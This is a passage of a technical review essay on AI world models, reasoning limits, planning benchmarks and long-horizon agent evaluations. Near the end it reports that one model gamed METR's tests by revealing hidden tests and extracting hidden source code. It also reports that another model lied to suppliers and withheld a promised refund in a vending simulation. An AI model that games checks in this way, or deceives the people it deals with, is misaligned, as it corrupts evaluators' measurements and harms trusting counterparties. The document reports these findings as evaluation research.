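*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the agent's choices aren't random. A randomised agent still has to encode the probabilities if δ is below one half. Above that limit, it could toss a coin between the red and green buttons every time. It would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the probabilities.

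Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough for agents that don't randomise. The observer can offer the robot a choice between failing to open the door once and getting through it several times in a row. For the 70% door, the probability of failing once is 30%, compared with 34% for getting through three times in a row and 24% for four times. A perfect agent therefore switches from getting through to failing when the required number of successes rises from three to four. From that switch, the observer can calculate that the door opens between 68.2% and 72.4% of the time, using goals no deeper than 9.

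The other assumption is that the agent can see the whole state of the environment. Cifuentes proves that the result for randomised agents still holds when the agent can't, even if every state looks the same to it. Such an agent can't tell whether it has reached the door, but because the goals have no deadline, it can move at random and will eventually reach the door and push it as often as the goal requires. It needs knowledge only to choose which button to press at the start.

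The proof therefore shows little about what an agent in a partly hidden world must know to act well from moment to moment. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if the agent must also achieve its goals quickly. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state of the environment. Both conditions are normal in a shop, where bills have due dates and the owner judges the agent by the accounts.

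Other assumptions are harder to remove. One is that the agent can reach any state from any other, but a bankrupt shop may never reopen. Another is that the probabilities stay fixed, but customers' tastes change and competitors respond. Richens and colleagues expect realistic environments to demand even more of an agent, and they conclude that no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in a world too complicated to model. An agent in such a world would have to learn as it went, and it could learn no faster than new evidence arrived.

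An agent also needs less knowledge to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment than to adapt to changes in the environment. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned what causes what. If queues and complaints always rise together in a shop, an agent can use one to predict the other without knowing which causes which. But if the owner opened a second till and the queues disappeared, the agent would need to know whether queues cause complaints to predict whether complaints would fall too.

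### Accurate orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. When it predicted a planet's next position, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays where it is. It was also accurate on solar systems outside its training data.

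Newton's law of gravitation explains these paths. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like this law or had found patterns that predict orbits without explaining them, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

The researchers tested this by giving the network a small amount of further training on a new task and checking its predictions for cases it hadn't seen. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should predict forces well after seeing a few examples, but this one predicted them poorly. A program that searched for the formula that best described the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One formula didn't include distance,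 and depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one of the masses. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time, so the test was possible to pass.

A network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello almost always predicted a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. It seemed to have learned as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

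The evidence is against the network having a complete and tidy model of the board, but what it had learned about the board was still useful for other tasks. After further training, it identified which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same type of network without the original training.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the path of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor, even though the models had certainly been trained on text about Newton. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem. These models are now more than a year old, and the test covered only five solar systems.

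### Was the network's design to blame?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so the network began training with no information that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. It learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

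Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates instead. Small errors then built up as it predicted further ahead, so the researchers added noise to the training data to make the network more robust. With these changes, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had.

To move the network from a Keplerian model to a Newtonian one, the researchers limited how many past positions it could use. A network with a long record of positions can continue the curve without computing forces. Over a short enough interval, however, Newton's laws determine the next position from just the current and previous ones. When the network was given only the most recent positions, its internal activity came to represent gravitational forces.

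So the same general type of network can learn either kind of model, and good predictions alone don't determine which one it learns. But Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits than the original study, and they knew they were looking for Newtonian mechanics and chose a restriction that suits it. A developer who doesn't know the laws of retail can't tell in advance how much of a shop's history an agent should see.

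### Do the two results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the term "world model", which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes as surprisingly ambiguous. Richens and colleagues use it to mean accurate estimates of what happens next. By that standard, the network that predicted orbits had an excellent model of how planets move. Vafa and colleagues also require the system to organise its knowledge around the true state of the world and apply it to new questions. A large table of correct predictions would satisfy only the first definition.

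The two studies also examine different systems. The orbit network takes no actions and has no goals, so the theorem does not apply to it. The network failed on a new kind of question, how strong the force is, while the theorem concerns new goals made from states and actions the agent already deals with.

The results are therefore compatible, but Vafa and colleagues' findings weaken one hope that Richens and colleagues draw from the theorem, that the model an agent acquires from simple tasks will help it with almost anything else. The agent may have the information in a form it can't easily use. For example, if an agent could steer a spacecraft into any orbit on request and met the theorem's conditions, its choices would reveal accurate predictions of how each engine burst changes the craft's path. But it could have learned those predictions separately for thousands of situations, without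 any rule that connects them. It might then reach every requested orbit around the stars it had trained on and still miss one around a heavier star.

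## What do step-by-step reasoning and added search change?

A policy that steers a spacecraft in one forward pass uses the same number of computation steps for a hard orbit as for an easy one. Developers can add computation by letting a model write out intermediate steps and read them back before it answers (a chain of thought), or by putting a search program around the network, as in AlphaGo and Leela.

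### Five cups

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after a long list of moves. Each move either swaps the first two cups or shifts every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front. The order of the moves matters, so counting swaps and shifts isn't enough. A swap followed by a shift turns ABCDE into EBACD, while a shift followed by a swap gives AEBCD.

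A person would keep the current order in mind and update it after each move. That takes one step per move, so a network with a fixed number of layers runs out of them on a long enough list. Joining steps in pairs is faster, as it was for routes on the robot's grid. Each pair of neighbouring moves is merged into a single rearrangement, then those rearrangements are merged in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 moves and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds still grows with the list.

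Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain why this is a problem for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Earlier proofs had shown that everything a transformer can compute in one pass falls within a class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems if it can grow wider for longer inputs and its parts can take majority votes. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, which allows the number of layers to grow slowly with the input, as the merging method requires. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can track four cups or fewer.

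Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can track five cups in one pass for lists of swaps of every length, however well it is trained.

The theorem means that any one-pass method a network learns must fail on some sufficiently long list, but it doesn't rule out success at any particular length. A network with enough layers for ten rounds of merging could in principle handle 1,000 moves, and large language models have dozens of layers.

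### What writing down the steps adds

A transformer that writes the new order after every move avoids the problem. It needs only the order it has just written and the next move to produce the next line. There are 120 possible orders and two kinds of move, so a table with 240 entries covers every case. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a transformer exists for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and that it needs only one more written step than there are items in the input.

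The hard part of the proof is showing how the network finds the right place in the list. After writing 37 orders, it has to fetch the 38th move, although it has no counter. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the network computes a fraction that depends on its position, and a rescaling operation turns matching positions into identical lists of numbers. Attention then compares these lists to select the right move.

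How much the written steps help depends on how many there are. In this table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, so not five cups at every length |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, but still not find out whether a route exists through any network of one-way streets |
| About n | Track five cups, or do any other task that needs a fixed number of states |
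| About n² | Find out whether a route exists through any network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

The negative entries depend on widely accepted conjectures, such as the one about TC⁰ and NC¹. The positive ones assume idealised attention, split equally among the best matches, and a slightly modified rescaling step. All the entries let the precision of the network's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises work by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, who found that written steps also let a transformer with few layers and fixed precision solve problems that would otherwise need many layers.

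An existence proof doesn't show that training would find such a network. A model trained only on lists of moves and final answers, for example, has no examples of the intermediate orders. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this gap, but note that limits on what a network can compute are also limits on what it can learn. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) claims to prove that training can succeed. The amount of text is also a practical obstacle. For a map with 10,000 junctions, n² steps would be 100 million tokens.

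### Blocks under other names

The first experiments in this dispute tested models that reasoned briefly or not at all. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 did worse on problems that required longer sequences of dependent steps. The paper was one of several studies from that period that described language models as sophisticated pattern matchers.

*PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from Kambhampati's group, tested planning more directly. Its best-known task is Blocksworld, in which a model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same rules but renames the actions and conditions, so that picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and having an empty hand becomes "harmony". Early language models solved some of the ordinary puzzles but at most a few percent of the renamed ones, as Kambhampati's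 idea of approximate retrieval predicts.

OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering. In tests by Kambhampati's group, reported in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 52.8% of the Mystery versions. When the researchers replaced the misleading words with random strings, it solved 37.3%, where earlier models had solved none. These puzzles had only three to five blocks, and accuracy fell quickly on a harder set.

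The same group's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) compared the length of o1-preview's reasoning on each puzzle with the work a search program would need to solve it. The two did not rise together, which is some evidence that the model wasn't searching systematically. As late as February 2025, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* tested twenty models, called them "poor planners" and recommended conventional planning programs instead.

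### The Tower of Hanoi

The dispute became much more public in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models failed completely beyond a certain level of difficulty. The Apple researchers used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

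"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and a pair of DeepSeek models in the same way. On easy puzzles, the versions that answered directly did as well or better and used far fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning reached that point at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

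Two further results seemed to count against the models. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their limit on output length. And on the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same point even when the prompt included a correct algorithm and they only had to follow it.

Critics replied that the test counted limits on output length as failures of reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did very well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves. Listing all 32,767 moves would have exceeded Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit of about 64,000 tokens, which allows fewer than two tokens per move. According to the same paper, a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one, because each move in the puzzle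 follows from a simple rule. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some of Apple's test items had no solution.

These objections remove only some of the evidence. At eight disks, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves about 250 tokens for each move, so lack of space can't explain failures there. Occasional slips might explain them, since a model with a 99% chance of getting each move right would complete all 255 moves less than 8% of the time. The program test was preliminary, and it may partly have measured memory, because the recursive solution appears in many textbooks. Still, it suggests that the models knew the procedure but had trouble carrying it out, which would also explain why giving them the procedure didn't improve their results in Apple's study.

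The most telling result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The standard twelve-disk solution begins by moving the ten smallest disks to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disk solution. A model following the procedure with occasional slips should have got about equally far in both. This is a near-miss failure of the kind Yudkowsky described, though the evidence comes from one model and no more than 25 attempts at each size.

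In another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of people had to cross a river under rules about who could be left with whom. The model failed with three pairs, one of the solvable cases, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had few examples to learn from because larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web.

### Newer models against planning programs

The Apple results are now more than a year old, and later models do much better on harder planning tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with a 2026 model) tested models on eight types of task from an international planning competition, with 45 new tasks of each type. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in PlanBench's standard set. The models had no tools and one attempt at each task, and a separate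 program checked every step of every plan. The researchers then repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names.

| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

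Out of 360 tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 planning competition. When everything in the tasks was given a random name, Gemini solved 6% fewer tasks, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, and GPT-4.1 solved none. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random. The old claim that language models can plan only when the words are familiar therefore no longer holds, at least for the best models.

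Memory might still explain some of the result. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a disguised puzzle, for example working out that a game about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. It did this with only four of the eight types of task. But the model solved seven fewer tasks after renaming in both groups, so recognising the puzzle doesn't seem to have limited the loss. Corrêa and colleagues can't rule out that the model had seen similar tasks of the other four types and used them without this showing in its written reasoning.

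The models are also better at long plans than the Tower of Hanoi results suggested. Several of their valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for moving passengers by elevator. Such plans consist largely of repeated routines. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method wastes moves, but it always works without search, and the test accepted any valid plan.

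The planning programs still did clearly better than the language models on some tasks. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of the 45 Sokoban puzzles and 31 of the planetary rover tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 and 16. The programs also ran on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per task, often only seconds, whereas the language models required large clusters of specialised chips. The comparison doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

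### Search with a learned guide

The other way to add computation is to use a learned component inside a search program, as in AlphaGo Zero. In planning, the learned component is often a heuristic, an estimate of how many steps remain to the goal. A program can use the heuristic without search, by always taking the action that leads to the lowest estimate, or it can use the heuristic to guide a search.

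Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, compared both uses of the same heuristic. Their search keeps a list of all the actions it could try next, from every position it has reached, and gives each the score

score = steps taken so far + 2 × estimated steps remaining.

The search tries the action with the lowest score, adds the new options to the list and repeats. In training, each solution shows how many steps actually remained from every position along the way. The network learns from these numbers, and its better estimates make the next search shorter. It works with any number of objects because it passes information along the relations between them, such as one block being on top of another.

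| Test | Solved without search | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 10 by 10 with four boxes | 68% | 100% |
| The Witness, a maze puzzle | 67% | 100% |
| PushWorld, easiest level | 47% | 100% |
| Floortile, robots painting a floor | 20% | 28% |
| Transport, delivering packages | 73% | 57% |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner, collecting and using tools | 100% | 27% |

Search helped most in puzzles where a single wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Sokoban, it examined 207 positions per puzzle on average, compared with 3,150 for the planning program LAMA.

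On the last three tests, search made the system worse. The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks, and some types of task offer an enormous number of actions at every step. Aichmüller and colleagues found that, on such large tasks, the network could still identify the best available action but no longer estimated distances accurately. For example, the first two options might have estimates of 90 and 95 steps. The program takes the first and finds that the new options have estimates of 110 and 120. Without search, it takes the one with 110, which may well be right. With search, it goes back to the option with 95 because that estimate is lower than 110, and it can waste its whole search budget this way.

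Adding search to a policy doesn't always improve it, because search requires estimates that remain comparable across distant positions, while a policy only has to rank its immediate options correctly. In Blocksworld, a network trained on tasks with fewer than 30 blocks could solve one with 488 blocks without any search. Success so far outside the training data is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a network stores only shallow patterns.

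Search cannot always supply a starting point for learning. On a sliding-tile puzzle with 24 tiles, search solved none of the training examples, so the network had no solutions to learn from and later failed all 1,000 tests.

### Policies that a language model writes

*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which GPT-6 Astra writes a short set of rules for each type of task, and a simple program then follows them without calling the model again. The rules can refer to the goal, for instance to a block that isn't yet where it should be, so one set covers every goal that can be stated in that type of task.

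Most rules must lead to a solution whichever matching object the program picks. Where GPT-6 Astra can't find such a rule, it can write a choice rule instead. For example, if two boxes in Sokoban can be pushed and one of the pushes would ruin the puzzle, the program tries one box and comes back to the other if that fails. The choice rules show exactly where the policy needs search. The policy for peg solitaire, in which the player removes pegs by jumping over them, has only five rules. Two of these are choice rules, one for which peg to move and one for where it should land.

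Other programs test whether each proposal's rules could run forever, and then whether the policy solves every training task. A second copy of the model looks for tasks on which the policy fails, and the first copy revises the policy. For most types of task that needed no choice rules, the first proposal was good enough, and the whole process cost between one and three dollars.

The policies solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, most of them in under a second. Levitron, the best of three planning programs in the comparison, solved 1,398. Except in two types of task, training tasks had at most 65 objects, while test tasks had up to 19,615.

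The total combines two very different results. On the types of task where the policies had no choice rules, they solved 1,486 of 1,500 tasks without ever going back on a decision, while Levitron, the conventional planner, solved 1,117. On the other types, which need extensive search, Levitron did better, solving 281 of 390 tasks to the policies' 223. With three options at each of ten choices, the program may have to try 88,573 sequences, and the hardest tasks contained far more than ten choices.

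This is strong evidence that much planning needs no search at the moment of acting if someone has already found the right rules. The search happened earlier, while the model and the checking programs worked on the policy. In Millidge's terms this is amortised optimisation, but the result is a readable procedure instead of millions of parameters. The checkers' proof that it works covers the training tasks but not the test tasks.

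Drexler and colleagues also proved limits on these policies. A policy that passes their test to rule out running forever can produce only plans whose length grows as a power of the number of objects. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so no such policy can solve it at all sizes, even though a language model can write an ordinary program that does. And unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, a policy without choice rules can't solve every solvable case of some standard planning problems, so those problems still require some search.

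### One deep system, or many shallow steps?

These results can be read as showing that a model with a chain of thought, or a network inside a search program, is no longer a shallow system, whatever its individual steps are like. It can also be seen as still doing pattern recognition, only many times. The cup-tracking transformer fits both descriptions, since each step is a look-up in a table of 240 entries and the whole is a correct procedure for lists of any length. An ordinary computer also works by repeatedly applying small fixed rules. So repeating pattern recognition is a weakness only if the steps don't produce a procedure that works beyond familiar cases, which experiments can test.

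One such test is to compare long tasks with short ones. If a model follows a procedure and occasionally slips, it should be about as likely to make a mistake on any given move in a long task as in a short one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this test on the Tower of Hanoi, where the opening moves for ten and twelve disks are identical. Repeating the comparison with current models would be easy and would reveal more than their overall scores. The cups would also make a good test, since a researcher can generate unlimited new lists and compare a model that has to answer at once with one that can write out its steps first.

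Changing the names tests whether the procedure depends on familiar words, and the best model now performs nearly as well as the planning programs on the renamed tasks. A stricter test would use newly invented rules, because all eight types of task in the study by Corrêa and colleagues come from a public 2023 competition and may have appeared in the models' training data. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a current model might pass such a test.

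The length of a model's reasoning is harder to interpret. A system that searches should write more when a puzzle has more dead ends, and o1-preview did not. But a model that solves Blocksworld by first putting every block on the table doesn't need to search, so its reasoning should grow with the number of blocks, not dead ends. The test is therefore informative only for puzzles like Sokoban, where nobody knows a compact rule that avoids search. Researchers could compare Sokoban puzzles that have equally long solutions but different numbers of wrong pushes that look promising. If a model's reasoning grew with the number of wrong pushes and its success rate didn't fall, that would be good evidence of search. If its success depended mainly on how closely a puzzle resembled published ones, that would suggest it relies more on pattern recognition.

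On present evidence, the first reading fits the best systems better when the task has exact rules and a goal that a program can check. It fits less well when solutions require extensive search, where both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the policies written by GPT-6 Astra fell behind conventional planners. All of these tests also supplied the information that makes extra steps useful. The cup tracker can rely on its next line because its table of moves is correct. A shopkeeper working through the effects of a price cut on paper has no such table, and if he misjudges in the first line how customers will react, the remaining lines only carry that mistake forward.

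## How do language-model agents fare on long, open-ended tasks?

A mistake does more damage when more of the later work depends on it. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. If p is 0.99, half of all attempts have failed by step 69. If p is 0.999, half have failed by step 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

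Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express this as

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where H is the number of steps that an agent can complete with probability s. LeCun had used similar assumptions in 2023 to argue that language models were doomed, because their errors compound. Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Once a model is already accurate, small gains per step add a great deal to the length of task it can finish.

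The formula doesn't account for agents correcting their own errors. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and corrects nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it manages 693 steps instead of 69. How much this helps depends on whether the task's errors can be undone. For example, a shopkeeper can recount the ice cream after a miscount but can't take back an insult to a supplier.

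### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan they are given. Each model received a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and worked without written reasoning. All but the two smallest almost always got the first addition right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its attempts. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

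However, the error rate rose as the task went on. To find out whether the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes were responsible, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. They checked whether the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

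Both causes mattered. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect at turn 100. When it contained errors, they made more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. If so, this is unhelpful pattern-matching, in which the model copies its own poor performance.

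Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training by reward may have made them aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or they may have ignored their earlier answers, which didn't appear in their reasoning. Removing the history helped models without reasoning, but an agent that runs a shop can't discard its history, because it needs to know what it has already ordered.

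Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single turn. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps. These figures date from September 2025. A model can divide the task into separate sums, so the results don't show that it could complete 2,176 steps that each depend on the last.

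### Time horizons

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR gives a model several attempts at each task and fits the curve

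P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | 50% time horizon | When METR reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | January 2026 |
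| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | May 2026 |

The January figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) estimates that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a calculation error that had inflated its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, so the January figures for those models are somewhat too high.

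If an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, this would be 3 hours 51 minutes. But figures from *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) imply an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.10.

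Some of this gap arises because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's fitted curve a lot. When METR's analyst counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was then between 0.2 and 0.25, still below 0.32.

The rest probably reflects differences between tasks of the same length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the others. Such differences lower the ratio. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every 2 hours of task length on half of the tasks, and with every 50 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 6 hours 54 minutes and its 80% horizon 1 hour 23 minutes, a ratio of 0.20, even though its failure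 rate per hour is constant on each kind of task.

Many failures therefore seem to come from particular things a model can't do, rather than from inevitable random slips. This fits the patchy mixture of general and shallow patterns that researchers found in chess networks. It also means that a 12-hour horizon is a poor guide to reliability. METR estimates that Opus 4.6 would fail one in five tasks that take a person 70 minutes.

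### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, The Decoder reports, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. About one estimate in five is probably wrong by more than a factor of four.

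A few tasks can also change the result considerably. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the public tasks that mattered most. The model seems to be especially good at improving a program's performance, which is a common type of problem among those tasks.

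Cheating was the main difficulty when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. In one task the model used its trial submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) puts the model's horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. When the model cheated, it pursued an objective effectively, but that objective was to pass the tests rather than do the work.

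Even an accurate time horizon would be weak evidence of how well agents pursue open-ended objectives. METR compares its tasks to what a new employee with no knowledge of the project could do from written instructions. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks parts of it.

### Games without a stated goal

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on games whose goals they have to work out for themselves, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes as one of the test's most significant hurdles. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

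Astra's 99.9% score from the same day came from a different harness. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it can see of its earlier work. The harness behind the 99.9% score uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score from the standard harness to compare models because that harness isn't tailored to any developer's model.

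The two scores come from the same trained network, so training doesn't explain the difference. On the standard harness, where the model had only its own notes, it apparently lost findings it would have needed later. Someone who wants an agent to do a job can reasonably care more about the higher score, because the job needs the whole system, not just the network. But good record-keeping accounted for more than a third of the marks even in short games with fixed rules.

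### Running a shop

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tests whether agents can stay coherent while running a business, a task with no final stage to complete. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each of these jobs is simple, so if an agent fails over a long run, the cause is unlikely to be a lack of skill at any one of them.

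Some runs exceeded 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, assume the goods had arrived, and never recover from the mistake. These failures showed no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up, so running out of context doesn't explain them.

Later models did better. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts a simulated year with $500. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with an average of about $5,000, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with about $8,000. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance.

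Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real goods and customers. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office at a loss. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. Customers also talked it into giving discounts. When one pointed out that this made little sense, Claude said it would stop, but it started again within days.

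In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly avoided loss-making weeks, though staff could still talk them into bad deals. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting a figure to a customer. This fixed rule, written by people, partly made up for the agent's poor judgement.

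### Research questions

Research is open-ended in a different way, since somebody has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table are no longer the kind a model was trained on. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. The team then asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

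The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, even though the agents had done all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The original authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

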